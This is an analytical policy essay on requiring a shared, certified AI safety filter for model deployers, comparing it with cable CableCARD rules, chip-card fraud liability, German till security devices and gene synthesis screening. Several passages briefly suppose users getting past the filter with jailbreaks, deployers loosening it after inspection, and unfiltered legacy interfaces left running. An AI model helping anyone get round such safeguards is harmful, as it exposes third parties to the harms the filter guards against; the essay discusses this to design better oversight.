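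Even a narrow list would need exemptions. Safety testers have to produce the harmful requests that a filter blocks. The EU's ban on child sexual abuse material allows lawful testing to check whether a system complies. Doctors, journalists and security researchers may also need answers that would be dangerous to give to other people.

The hard part is deciding who qualifies for an exemption. On Azure, Microsoft decides largely by whether the applicant is a managed customer. A public authority could instead consider what the applicant needs, what could go wrong and what other protections the applicant has. It could then relax one category for one product instead of switching off the whole layer. Exempting small companies altogether would defeat much of the mandate's purpose, because they are among the deployers least able to choose a layer themselves.

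People also need a way to challenge wrong blocks. The Chinese standard requires providers to accept complaints and set a time limit for handling them, but the providers decide the complaints themselves. In the EU, people can complain to the authorities about systems that break the intimate-imagery ban, but that doesn't help users of a compliant system that blocks too much.

Under a mandate, a deployer couldn't fix a wrong block by loosening its filter, so it would need an outside body to appeal to. A useful appeal would start with an error message that names the category that triggered the block, as Azure's does and Apple's doesn't. The reviewer could then look at the blocked text, with the user's permission, and decide whether the layer had applied its policy correctly. If it hadn't, the technical body should correct the layer for everyone. Otherwise, a snooker fan whose question about Judd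 Trump was blocked in one app could win an appeal and still have the same question blocked in another.

Few people will appeal over a single failed request, so the appeals body would also need regular samples of blocked messages, under strict privacy rules, to find groups of users whom the layer treats badly.

### Who is liable when a certified layer fails?

Suppose the parcel company installs a certified layer, doesn't change its settings and keeps it updated. A customer gets past it with a new jailbreak, obtains instructions for a weapon and injures someone. If the company is fully liable, it pays for the failure of a component that it had to use and couldn't change. If the company is immune, it has little reason to add protections of its own or to act when it sees attacks succeeding.

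The law could instead presume that a deployer who runs the certified layer correctly has taken reasonable care. The injured person could overturn the presumption by showing that the deployer knew about the jailbreak and did nothing, or had tampered with the layer. SB 813 linked certification to liability by offering certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage.

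The supplier should normally pay if it ignored a reported flaw or misled the certifier. Making it pay for every miss would encourage it to block far too much, because it would not have to pay for the harm that wrong refusals do to users. But if neither the deployer nor the supplier was careless, the injured person might get nothing. A compulsory insurance fund, financed by a small charge on each certified layer, could cover those cases.

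Any legal protection would also have to cover only the harms the layer checks for. Suppose a thief tricks the parcel assistant into changing an address and steals a package. A certified filter for weapon instructions could not have prevented the theft, so its certificate shouldn't help the company defend against the customer's claim.

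## How American cable television tried common reliance

A law that makes every company use the same safety layer doesn't make the supplier maintain it. American regulators faced this problem with cable television, because the companies that supplied the security component also competed with the firms that needed it.

Cable operators encrypt their channels so that only subscribers can watch them, and a set-top box decrypts the signal. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress told the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to make sure people could buy these boxes from companies other than their cable operator. Congress hoped for a retail market as lively as the one for telephones, according to the FCC's *Expanding Consumers’ Video Navigation Choices* (2016). Congress also barred the FCC from making rules that would put the security of programmes at risk.

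Cable operators used very different security systems, so a manufacturer couldn't easily build one box that worked everywhere. In 1998 the FCC told operators to offer decryption as a separate part by July 2000. Under this arrangement, called separable security, operators would keep control of the security, and outside firms could compete on everything else, such as menus and recording. The separate part became the CableCARD, a device about the size of a credit card.

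Suppose a customer buys a digital recorder from TiVo, which competes with the boxes that cable operators supply. She gets a card from her operator and inserts it in the recorder, and the operator pairs the two. The card then decrypts the channels she pays for. If she moves to another city, she can keep the recorder and get a card from the new operator.

### Why operators had to use the card too

The FCC banned cable operators from deploying new boxes with built-in security from January 2005, rather than letting them supply cards to outsiders while continuing to build decryption into their own boxes. Under this rule, known as the integration ban, the boxes operators leased to subscribers would need the same cards as TiVo's boxes.

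The argument for the ban is that operators have more reason to make the cards work well if their own boxes use them. If only TiVo's recorders use cards, the operator has to pay for improving them while a competitor gets much of the benefit. TiVo told the FCC that operators might gain from faulty cards, because frustrated customers would go back to renting a box. When an operator's own boxes also use cards, a faulty card interrupts its own service, and the operator has to design new services to work with cards.

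The FCC's *Implementation of Section 304 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2005), an order that defended the ban, calls this "common reliance" and presents it as one of the few reasonable ways to make operators put effort into a market that helped their competitors. It warns that the alternative could be much more intrusive regulation. A regulator can order a company to support a competitor's product, but the regulator then has to define "support" and keep checking that the company provides it.

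TiVo's best example was a card that could decrypt several channels at once, which would let people record one programme while watching another. The industry had a specification for this "multistream" card in 2003, but TiVo didn't expect the card until 2006, when operators were due to start using cards in their own boxes. TiVo said operators had no business reason to hurry before then. The operators replied that no rule required the card and that they had already placed orders. The timing fits TiVo's explanation, but new hardware can also take three years to develop when nobody is delaying it.

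The operators' trade association, NCTA, argued that the ban was unnecessary because operators wanted to keep their subscribers whatever box they used, and the rules already required operators to supply and support cards. NCTA also feared that operators would have to delay new services until other manufacturers could offer them. The FCC answered that operators could launch services whenever they liked, as long as the services didn't interfere with other companies' equipment. It added that the ban had another purpose besides ensuring support for the cards, since built-in security discouraged customers from switching to a box from a shop.

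In 2001, operators had offered another solution: letting shops sell boxes with the operators' security already built in. They promised to buy a box back if the customer moved outside their area. The manufacturers Motorola and Scientific Atlanta found little interest among retailers, who objected that operators could still obstruct competing products. Shops selling these boxes would also have depended on the operators for their products.

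The cable industry challenged the ban in court three times and lost each time, according to the FCC's *Implementation of Section 304 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2010). In 2006 the court deferred to the FCC's prediction that a retail market would not develop properly without common reliance. The ruling upheld the ban, but it didn't show that common reliance would be enough to create the market.

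### Two postponements and some exemptions

The ban took effect two and a half years late. In December 2002 the cable and electronics industries agreed on a standard for televisions that could use the cards. In April 2003 the FCC moved the deadline from January 2005 to July 2006 because it wanted to see how the market developed. In March 2005 it moved the deadline again, to July 2007, because operators were working on a replacement for the cards.

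The replacement was downloadable security, in which a box would leave the factory without decryption software and download it from the operator when the customer connected it. Operators and outside manufacturers could then rely on the same software without paying for a card and a slot. The FCC agreed that this would satisfy the ban, even though no part of the box would be physically separate, because it cared about whether everyone depended on the same security. It also didn't want to force operators to redesign their boxes for cards just as something cheaper arrived.

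Each postponement was reasonable, but the delay was risky for manufacturers deciding whether to keep making devices. TiVo warned that postponing the ban would have the same effect as abolishing it, because the company would struggle to justify further investment in products that used cards. The FCC disagreed and pointed to a new recorder TiVo was developing. When the ban took effect in July 2007, operators complied by putting cards in their boxes, because downloadable security wasn't ready.

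The FCC also offered to consider waivers for cheap, limited boxes that would let people with old analogue televisions watch digital channels. It didn't expect to grant waivers for boxes with advanced features, such as recording or high definition. Those boxes would still need cards, so operators would still have a strong reason to make the cards work. In 2010 the FCC exempted all boxes that could only receive signals and had no recorder.

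Satellite companies were exempt from the start because shops already sold satellite boxes that worked throughout the continental United States. Cable operators complained that they bore a cost their satellite competitors avoided. The exemption seems to have outlasted its justification. In 2016 the FCC observed that unaffiliated companies no longer appeared to sell satellite boxes.

### The same card, but a different installation

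Between the start of the ban and the autumn of 2010, operators deployed more than 22.75 million leased boxes with cards. Devices bought in shops contained only 531,000 cards.

The leased boxes came with the card already installed, so subscribers never had to handle it. A customer who bought a recorder needed someone to install a card at home, and many operators insisted on sending their own technician. These installations often went badly. The FCC gave two possible explanations without deciding between them. Technicians might have had too little practice, since only 1 percent of devices came from shops, or operators might have been indifferent or reluctant to help a competitor.

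Common reliance couldn't fix installation problems because it covered only the card. If the card had stopped decrypting channels, millions of the operators' own customers would have complained. But when a technician failed to pair a card with a TiVo, the boxes those customers leased from the operator kept working.

The devices also differed in the services they could use. Under the 2003 standard, a television with a card could receive signals but couldn't send requests back to the operator, so its owner couldn't use the operator's video on demand. Some operators then began using switched digital video, which uses the network more efficiently by sending certain channels only when a subscriber's box requests them. The owner of a one-way television could therefore lose channels she was paying for, while the operators' own two-way boxes could still receive them.

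In 2010 the FCC tried to fix the system with new rules for cable operators. Operators had to give retail devices access to the switched channels and supply multistream cards unless a customer asked for the older type. They had to charge the same price for a card in a leased box as for one in a customer's own box, and if a package included box rental, they had to reduce its price for customers who brought their own. They also had to let customers install cards themselves when the manufacturer provided instructions. The rule, in the FCC's *CableCARD support* (2020), requires operators to mention self-installation whenever a customer asks for a card.

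The FCC had hoped common reliance would make these detailed instructions unnecessary. The instructions didn't end the complaints, either. According to the trade publication Cablefax, TiVo told the FCC at a meeting in 2015, five years after the repairs, about a *USA Today* columnist who had needed many calls, several tweets and two visits before Verizon installed his card. TiVo also complained that Verizon charged $5 for a card, more than twice what most operators charged. TiVo chose these examples to support its case, so they don't show how often installations failed.

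John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Cablefax that people had expected the card to be "like popping a SIM card in your phone". But the cards varied between operators, and sometimes between markets served by the same operator. Once an operator had paired a card with a device, the customer couldn't use it in another device until the operator unpaired it.

### Repeal, and a different kind of rule

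The FCC also began looking for a successor to the card in 2010. Film and television companies didn't yet trust software to protect their programmes, so the FCC considered an adapter called AllVid. Every operator would have had to install one in the customer's home, between its network and the customer's box, and any manufacturer could have built equipment that worked with it. The FCC never formally proposed a rule requiring the adapter.

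The card standard also lost its legal basis. The FCC had adopted it in 2003 together with limits on the copy protection that television companies could use. EchoStar, a satellite company, challenged the limits, and in 2013 a court ruled that the FCC had no authority to apply them to satellite companies. The FCC had argued that the limits were inseparable from the rest of the rules, so the court struck down the card standard too. Operators still had to keep security separate, but they were no longer required to use a CableCARD. A legislature that wants a common AI safety layer could avoid this by writing the law so that the requirement stands even if a court strikes down another provision.

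In late 2014 Congress voted to end the integration ban, effective 4 December 2015. It also told the FCC's chairman to appoint a committee of experts to recommend a downloadable system. The committee split between operators, who wanted customers to watch through the operators' apps, and electronics companies, which wanted standard connections that would let them design their own menus.

By the time the ban ended, the nine largest operators had supplied about 618,000 cards for devices that customers owned. The operators' own boxes contained about 54 million, or about 87 times as many. After the ban, operators still had to support the cards in devices sold in shops, but they no longer had to use them in their own new boxes.

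Two months later, the FCC proposed a rule based on parity instead of common reliance. Operators could use one security system in their own boxes and another for outside devices. The second system had to give those devices the same channels, picture quality and recording rights, and operators couldn't control the company that licensed it. The proposal was partly a response to companies that said a single system for the whole industry would give hackers a "single point of attack", and the FCC agreed that requiring one standard would create too much potential for vulnerability.

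Parity gives the supplier more freedom, but it brings back the problem common reliance was meant to solve. The FCC asked whether an operator could choose a system for outsiders that needed too much computing power from their devices. Under common reliance, an operator that did this would slow down its own boxes too.

The FCC never adopted the proposal. In September 2020, its *Expanding Consumers’ Video Navigation Choices* (2020) closed the proceeding and removed the rules on supporting the cards and reporting on them. The change took effect on 4 December 2020, according to the official notice, *Expanding Consumers’ Video Navigation Choices; Commercial Availability of Navigation Devices* (2020). Operators then still had to provide separable security, according to Next TV's *FCC Abandons CableCARD, Navigation Devices Rule Review*.

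Zatz Not Funny, a technology blog, quotes the 2020 order as saying that operators have "strong business incentives" to keep supporting customers' cards. NCTA made much the same argument in 2005, but the FCC kept the ban. The argument may have become stronger as streaming services gave subscribers more reasons to leave, but by 2020 few people still depended on that support.

### What the ban cost

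Before the ban, NCTA estimated that using a card would make a box $72 to $93 more expensive than the same box with built-in security, and that customers would pay an extra $2 to $3 a month for each box. The Consumer Electronics Association and Intel expected a card to cost $15 to $19 at first, and less as production grew. The estimates aren't fully comparable because NCTA's also included the slot for the card and expenses such as licences and warranties.

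The FCC accepted that customers would probably pay more in the short term. It expected card prices to fall and competition between manufacturers to save people money.

NCTA's *Saying Goodbye to the Integration Ban* puts the final cost at billions of dollars. That is plausible on NCTA's earlier estimate, because 54 million boxes at an extra $72 each would cost about $3.9 billion. Even if each card had cost only $15, operators would have spent about $810 million on cards for those boxes. That is roughly $1,300 for every card in a customer-owned device. NCTA also says the cards made boxes use more energy, but it gives no figures.

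There is little sign that competition made boxes cheaper for everyone, which could have justified the spending. In 2015 two senators surveyed large television companies and reported that about 99 percent of customers still rented their boxes, at an average of more than $231 per household each year. NCTA called the senators' account of costs and profits misleading, because operators have to buy the boxes they rent out.

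A law that made every AI developer use the same text classifier in its own products could impose a similar cost. A developer with a cheap and accurate probe like Anthropic's would have to pay for a second check it might not need. The FCC's approach to downloadable security suggests a less expensive rule, which would let a developer use its own probe as long as the same probe also protected outside companies that used the model on the developer's servers.

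### Did the rule fail, or did it come too late?

The ban didn't create the market Congress wanted, even though operators complied and used the cards in tens of millions of boxes.

In 2010, the FCC said part of the problem was that the ban came too late. Manufacturers had certified or verified 605 models of one-way televisions and other devices for use with the cards, but only 37 after the ban took effect. By the time operators had to depend on the cards, most manufacturers had given up on them. An earlier ban might have led to better cards while manufacturers were still interested.

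A shortage of compatible devices can't be the whole explanation. Manufacturers built at least six million, and one report puts the number above 15 million. Even on the lower figure, operators supplied only about one card for every ten devices. Many people had apparently bought a television with a card slot and never used the slot. An earlier ban wouldn't have given those televisions video on demand unless the industries had also agreed on a two-way standard. The industries had held more than 30 meetings by October 2004, but the FCC still called the negotiations "disappointing" the following March.

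Streaming apps explain the end of the cards better than they explain the cards' slow start. Retail devices had only 1 percent of the market by 2010, before operators' apps had spread. In 2016 the FCC still doubted that many people could use an app instead of a rented box. By 2020 all nine of the largest operators had apps for devices such as smart televisions and phones, and the FCC attributed the falling demand for cards to these apps. Customers could now choose their own device, but they generally had to use the operator's app and menus on it.

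The few outside products that succeeded may still have helped people who never bought one. The FCC credited the card rules with driving innovations such as high-definition recording and setting recordings remotely. But the FCC was judging its own rules, and some of these features might have appeared without them.

The evidence suggests that the ban came late and was too narrow. It made operators depend on the card, but installation and two-way services mattered just as much to customers.

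### Does the developer use its own layer?

Common reliance suggests checking whether an AI developer that makes outside companies use a safety layer also runs its own products through that layer.

Suppose a developer rents its model to the parcel company and also sells its own delivery assistant, and the compulsory layer starts blocking harmless questions about lithium batteries. If only the parcel company's assistant uses the layer, the developer has little reason to fix the problem quickly and might even win some of the parcel company's customers. The developer has more reason to act if its own assistant uses the layer too, because its customers will also complain.

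The test is hard to apply today because companies disclose so little, as the uncertainty about Apple's own features shows. A developer could easily settle the question by publishing which layer and settings each of its products uses.

The cable case shows why using the same classifier wouldn't be enough. The developer's products should also have the same thresholds as outside companies' products, unless there is a good reason for a difference, and should get updates at the same time. This is why the order in which Anthropic updated Claude Fable 5's classifiers matters. Outside companies also need the same information as the developer when the safety layer blocks something. If an Apple feature used the same guardrails as the app one sec but could see which category had triggered them, Apple would have little reason to notice that one sec's makers can't see the category.

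A regulator could check some of this by sending the same messages to the developer's own app and to an outside app that uses the same model. If the outside app blocked far more of them, the developer would have to explain why. The reason might be innocent, since each app gives the model different instructions. A developer might also need looser settings for a specialised product, such as one for doctors. The regulator could allow exceptions for minor products, similar to the waivers for cheap cable boxes, as long as the developer's most popular products depended on the common layer.

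Common reliance should be easier to achieve with AI when the developer runs the model itself. The developer can send everyone's requests through the same servers, so nobody has to visit the parcel company to install a card. Installation could again be harder for outsiders when companies run the layer on their own machines, because they would have to follow instructions and wait for help with a setup that the developer's engineers already know.

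The test also matters more for a developer that mainly sells its own apps and competes with the companies that rent its model, because it has less reason to listen to those companies. NCTA's argument that operators wanted to keep their subscribers applies well to a developer that earns most of its money from outside companies, which can complain or move to another model if the layer blocks too much.

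### Whom the layer protects

Unlike an AI safety layer, a CableCARD protected the cable operator's revenue by stopping people from watching channels they hadn't paid for. Operators therefore wanted strong encryption in every box, including TiVo's. The FCC could leave the strength of the security largely to them and focus on whether outside companies could use it.

A safety layer mainly protects people other than the developer and its customers, such as someone injured by a stranger who used a model to help do it. If the layer misses a dangerous request, the developer may face bad publicity or a lawsuit, or it may lose nothing.

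The two cases also differ in why an outside company would want the component. TiVo wanted a card because its recorder couldn't decrypt cable channels without one, but the parcel company's assistant works without a filter. Common reliance gives the supplier a reason to maintain the filter, but doesn't motivate a reluctant deployer to install it.

Common reliance could even make the safety layer weaker. A developer that uses the layer in its own products will hear from customers about wrong refusals and delays. Building a more accurate classifier is the best response, but making the existing one less strict is cheaper. A cable operator, by contrast, would have risked its own income if it had weakened the encryption to make its cards less annoying.

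A rule for AI would therefore need to limit misses as well as require common reliance, and someone other than the developer would have to set the limit and test whether the classifier meets it. Complaints from the developer's own customers would then push the developer to improve the classifier so that it produces fewer false positives without exceeding the limit on misses.

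## Payment cards, cash registers and gene synthesis

The cable rule was meant to make suppliers look after a security component by making them depend on it. American card networks needed millions of shops to buy equipment that mainly protected banks, and got most shops to buy it by changing who paid for fraud. Germany passed a law requiring a security device in electronic tills. Governments have mostly let companies that make synthetic DNA decide whether to screen orders.

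### Chip cards and the shop with the old terminal

A card's magnetic stripe carries the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. The chip on a newer card generates a unique code for each transaction, which makes copied data practically useless for another purchase. The chip system is called EMV, for Europay, Mastercard and Visa, and a joint venture called EMVCo sets its technical specifications.

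The chip only helps if the shop's terminal can read it. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally absorbed the loss when someone paid with a counterfeit, so a shop that bought a chip terminal was paying to reduce the bank's losses. Governments pushed for the switch to chip terminals in some other countries, but in the United States card networks such as Visa and Mastercard brought it about by changing their own rules.

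From 1 October 2015, a shop bore the loss from a counterfeit card if the real card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. If both the bank and the shop had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank still paid. Suppose a thief copies the magnetic stripe of a chip card and uses the copy to buy a $400 phone from a shop with an old terminal. When the cardholder complains, her bank refunds her and takes the $400 back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that the new rule shifted losses to merchants through chargebacks.

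The networks could find old terminals without sending inspectors, because the record of a payment shows whether the terminal read a chip. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, chip payments rose from under 5 percent of in-person transactions in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022. According to Visa figures reported by PYMNTS, the number of merchant locations accepting chips grew from 392,000 to more than 3.5 million, about three-quarters of American storefronts.

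In March 2016, four out of five merchants still had not switched on their chip readers, mainly because of a backlog in the certifications that banks required, according to *Americans Have Had Chip Cards for a Year*. Some merchants said their fraud bills had soared while they waited. That July, Visa temporarily stopped banks from charging merchants for counterfeit fraud of less than $25. A law that made deployers liable from a fixed date for going without a certified AI safety layer could likewise punish them for certification delays.

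Merchants also sued, alleging that Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover had conspired to impose nearly identical rules on the same day so that shops couldn't steer customers towards a network with easier terms. The networks denied wrongdoing but settled for a total of $231.7 million, according to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M*, and the liability rule remains in force. *Credit Card Chip Settlement*, by the merchants' lawyers at Robbins LLP, describes a class of hundreds of thousands of merchants and nearly a decade of litigation.

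Because the case settled, no court decided whether the coordination was illegal. AI developers who agreed among themselves to require the same filter in all their contracts could still face a similar claim. A statute requiring the filter would greatly reduce that risk.

### Did fraud fall, or move?

Visa (2018) says chip technology cut in-person counterfeit fraud by 82 percent at merchants that had adopted it. That may well be true, but the figure excludes shops without chip terminals, where criminals could still use copied magnetic stripes, and online sales, where the chip does nothing.

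Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, give a fuller picture for the central bank, using a survey of card networks:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person payments made by chip, by value | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud, such as online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

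In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion and remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. Total card fraud was about 13.5 cents per $100 spent in both years.

Some criminals surely moved online, but people were also shopping online more, which gave criminals more to steal there whatever happened in shops. In another briefing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Hayashi looked at the rate of online fraud on ordinary debit cards. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, it rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chips could have had much effect, and by less than 2 cents over the next two years. In many countries that adopted chips in the 2000s, online fraud jumped straight afterwards. Hayashi suggests two reasons why this didn't happen in the United States: American companies already had fairly good tools against online fraud, and criminals had less reason to move because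 in-person fraud was still easy.

The counterfeit figures support the second reason. On the same networks, counterfeit fraud on debit cards fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents in 2021. It was 8.0 cents in 2023, according to Hayashi's 2026 update for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. In Australia and France, the rate was around 0.1 cents in 2021.

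American cards kept their magnetic stripes, and a terminal that can't read a chip may fall back to the stripe. Hayashi thinks this may partly explain the rise after 2017, since criminals can copy stripe data onto a counterfeit card. An AI host could leave a similar gap if it added a safety layer to its new interface but kept an older, unfiltered one running so that customers' programs wouldn't break.

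The United States also used the chip with weaker settings than many other countries. Elsewhere, a customer usually had to enter a PIN, which makes a stolen card much less useful. American credit card networks, and the debit networks that share their systems, asked for a signature instead, and stopped asking for one in 2018. On those debit networks, fraud with lost or stolen cards rose from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.8 cents in 2023. So a French shop and an American shop could both have certified chip terminals but get quite different protection.

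### Where the losses went

The liability rule was meant to put the loss on whoever had the weaker equipment. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* reports who bore debit card fraud, in shops and online, for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Multiplying total losses by each party's share gives the loss per $100 of spending:

| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
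|---|---|---|
| Banks | 4.7 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Merchants | 3.0 cents | 8.8 cents |
| Cardholders | About 0.1 cents | 3.8 cents |
| Total | 7.8 cents | 17.6 cents |

The banks' share of losses fell from about 60 percent to 28 percent, but only because everyone else's losses grew. The liability shift explains part of this, but the central bank attributes the merchants' larger share mostly to the growth of online sales, for which merchants already bore most of the losses.

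The increase for cardholders is harder to explain. Neither consumer protection law nor the networks' rules on customers' losses changed between 2011 and 2021. Hayashi suggests that banks may have become stricter about refunds or customers more careless about reporting fraud, but says the cause is still unknown. A rule that divides losses between two companies doesn't guarantee that their customers stay protected.

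Card networks reward online merchants for checking a buyer's identity. If a shop does this through a protocol called 3D Secure, for example with a one-time password, the bank bears the loss from a fraudulent purchase instead of the shop. Deployers would get a similar reward under the proposal to presume that those running a certified AI layer have taken reasonable care. This reward may not be enough by itself to make use of the layer widespread, since American merchants have adopted 3D Secure less widely than those in Australia or the European Union.

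### Passing the inspection and keeping the rules

Businesses that handle card data also have to follow a security standard called PCI DSS, which covers how they store and protect the data. The card networks can't tell from a payment whether a business follows this standard, so the business has to show an assessor that it does.

Many businesses pass their annual assessment and then fall out of compliance. Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* reports Verizon's 2020 finding that 27.9 percent of organisations maintained full compliance, down from about 55 percent at the 2016 peak. Verizon had earlier found, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions, that 80 percent failed interim checks between annual assessments. Verizon sells security services, so it has an interest in finding problems, but it argues convincingly that an assessment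 only proves that a company complied at that moment, on the sample of sites and systems the assessor looked at.

A parcel company could likewise pass an annual inspection of its AI filter in May, then loosen the filter in June to stop customers complaining. Sending test requests at unpredictable times would catch this better than making the annual inspection more thorough.

The card standard also changes slowly. According to Verizon, it had 11 updates in its first 21 years. Businesses had until 31 March 2025 to comply with a version that took effect on 1 April 2024. That pace is reasonable for replacing equipment, but a safety component would need much faster updates to block new jailbreaks.

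### Germany's device for every electronic till

A shop can evade tax by deleting sales from its electronic till after the customer has left. A 2016 German law is meant to prevent this by requiring electronic tills to have a certified technical security device. According to the draft of the detailed ordinance, which Germany sent to the European Commission, the aim is to stop people from deleting or changing the records unnoticed.

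Suppose a baker sells a loaf for €4. The till sends the sale to the device, which gives it a number and a time, signs the record and stores it. If the baker later changes the recorded price to €1, the signature will no longer match. If he deletes the sale, its number will be missing. A tax inspector can export the records through a standard interface and use software to check for both problems.

The baker pays for the device. Its manufacturer has to get it certified by the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. According to BSI's *Certification of technical security devices*, the device needs a certificate showing that it works with other equipment as the technical guidelines require, and separate certification that it is secure. This lets several manufacturers compete while every inspector uses the same interface.

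The tax authorities have several ways to check. Businesses must register their tills and devices with the tax office and give customers receipts, according to DFKA (2020), the till industry's association. A decree from the finance ministry, Bundesministerium der Finanzen (2023), covers audits and inspections, failed devices, penalties, and a ban on advertising or selling tills that don't meet the rules. A similar ban would be useful for AI, because a regulator could monitor a few dozen firms that sell finished assistants far more easily than every shop that buys one.

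The law's starting date came before the market was ready. BSI (2018) published the first version of its main technical guideline in June 2018, and the duty was due to start on 1 January 2020, so manufacturers had about 18 months to design a device, get it certified and supply it to shops across the country. In February 2020, ZDH's *Handreichung für bargeldintensive Handwerksbetriebe* (2020), a guide for skilled trades, still explained what businesses should do if they couldn't upgrade because devices weren't available. The tax authorities had promised not to object for the time being.

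By July the BSI had certified several devices, which manufacturers sold as memory cards and USB sticks. The duty took full effect on 1 April 2021, 15 months late, after several postponements that a handbook from the publisher NWB attributes to the pandemic. PwC Deutschland's *BMF* (2023) reports that when the rules were about to extend to taximeters, the finance ministry again announced that it would tolerate missing devices after the deadline. A safer approach for AI would be to begin the compliance period only once deployers can buy certified layers from more than one supplier.

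Shops keep paying after installation, because the devices' signing certificates expire after some years and a shop may have to replace a device while its till still works. In *Zu den neuen Vorgaben des BSI bei der Kassendatenfiskalisierung*, Wagner and Groß (2024) complain that the BSI has built up a "parallel world" of administrative requirements that take more and more effort to meet. They question whether an agency should have so much power to make rules without the legislature. That objection would apply more strongly to a technical body that updated a compulsory AI filter every week, because its updates would change what people could read.

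The device also can't stop the simplest fraud, which is to take the customer's €4 and never enter the sale. The second part of *Zu den neuen Vorgaben des BSI bei der Kassendatenfiskalisierung* cites a 2021 analysis in which a German IT security association found this to be by far the most damaging form of manipulation. Compulsory receipts make it harder but don't prevent it, and the BSI itself recognised in 2020 that technical measures couldn't prevent it either. German law also doesn't require a business to have an electronic till, so a baker can still use a cash drawer. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can similarly avoid a rule on hosted services.

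### Gene synthesis: free tools and few legal duties

Laboratories order custom DNA by sending a sequence to a company that makes it. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. Many companies therefore use software to compare each order with sequences of concern, and they check who the customer is. If the software flags an order, an employee reviews it and may ask what the DNA is for.

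A company doesn't have to build its own screening software. IBBIS, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, offers the Common Mechanism, a free open-source program that companies can run on their own computers. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers a free screening service that uses encryption to keep customers' orders secret. Charities and other donors pay for much of this work. But a company still has to pay the people who follow up flagged orders, and free software reduces that cost only if it raises fewer false alarms.

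No single authority certifies screening tools for the whole industry. An international standard published in 2024 covers screening, but it is voluntary. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, requires its members to screen and has said that they account for about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity.

In early 2026, gene synthesis companies still had few legal duties to screen orders. In the United States, the White House issued a framework in 2024 that would require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. No federal statute required every synthesis company to screen. Britain's guidance, from October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech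 Act, but EU laws often take more than a year to pass and longer to apply, so a general requirement seemed unlikely to be in force by the end of 2026.

Companies that don't screen weaken the protection that the others pay for. A buyer refused by one company can try another, and the company that accepts the order gets the sale and saves the cost of screening. A careful company may also lose honest customers who don't want to answer questions or wait for a review. If it responds by screening less strictly, the whole industry's standard falls.

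The American framework works through buyers. A company that wanted to sell to federally funded universities would have to screen orders, even though no law required it to. Governments could similarly refuse to buy AI assistants that lack a certified safety layer, and large companies could put the same condition in their contracts. This would put pressure on suppliers that want to sell to these buyers, but it would not affect a supplier that caters to people looking for an unfiltered model.

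Some laboratories can also make short pieces of DNA on their own machines instead of ordering them. Screening then has to be built into the machine or happen when someone buys it. Downloadable models create much the same difficulty for AI.

### Exact checks and judgments of meaning

The card chip and the till device are easier to standardise than an AI filter, because each of them checks something exact.

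| Component | What it can check exactly | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Card chip | Whether the card produced the right code for this payment | Whether the person holding it is the owner |
| Till device | Whether someone changed or deleted a recorded sale | Whether the cashier recorded the sale |
| DNA screening | Whether an order matches a listed sequence | Whether a merely similar sequence is dangerous, or why the customer wants it |
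| AI filter | Whether a text contains a listed phrase | Whether the text would help someone do harm |

A payment code is either right or wrong, so terminals from two manufacturers should give the same result, and a certifier can work out that result in advance. Nobody has to choose a threshold or argue about whether a code is suspicious. A chip can still fail, but replacing it doesn't change what counts as a valid payment.

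DNA screening starts with a nearly exact check, but harmless organisms share genes with dangerous relatives, so a partial match may mean very little. Even an exact match doesn't show that an order is dangerous, since a vaccine laboratory may need the same sequence that a poisoner wants. Companies therefore find out who the customer is, and they have time to do so because the customer already expects to wait for delivery.

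An AI filter usually has to judge meaning from the start, and within seconds. Suppose someone asks the parcel company's assistant which cleaning products must never travel in the same box because they give off poisonous gas. A warehouse worker needs the answer to pack safely, but a person planning to hurt someone could type the same question. If nothing else in the conversation differs, even a better classifier can't tell them apart, so whoever sets the policy has to decide whether it is worse to refuse the worker or to answer the person planning harm.

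Certifying such a filter therefore differs from certifying a till device. The certifier can only measure how often the filter agrees with the people who labelled the test questions, and those people will sometimes disagree. Two filters could both pass and give opposite answers about the cleaning products.

The parts of an AI safety system that can be exact are good candidates for a common rule. Hosts could all use the same format for attestations, the signed records of which filter checked an answer. Like the baker's device, these would record nothing that bypassed the system. Services that handle pictures can compare them with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Rules about actions can also be exact, such as the rule that only the logged-in owner can redirect a package.

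When a filter has to judge what a text means, the DNA companies' practice is a better model than the chip. The filter could block detailed questions about dangerous viruses by default but allow them from researchers whose identity and workplace someone has verified. Such checks would be too slow and intrusive for questions about cleaning products, but they could work for a few subjects where a mistake could be catastrophic and most people with a good reason to ask belong to an institution.

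The card networks' liability rule would be harder to copy. A cardholder can spot a fraudulent charge on her statement and dispute it, and the payment record shows what equipment the shop used. Signed records could similarly let a court establish whether a deployer had run the required filter. But victims get no statement showing the dangerous advice that assistants have given to other people. If they can't trace a harm to an assistant, they can't file a claim, so a regulator would have to look for missing filters before anyone gets hurt.

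## What an outside filter cannot catch, and what changes when everyone shares it

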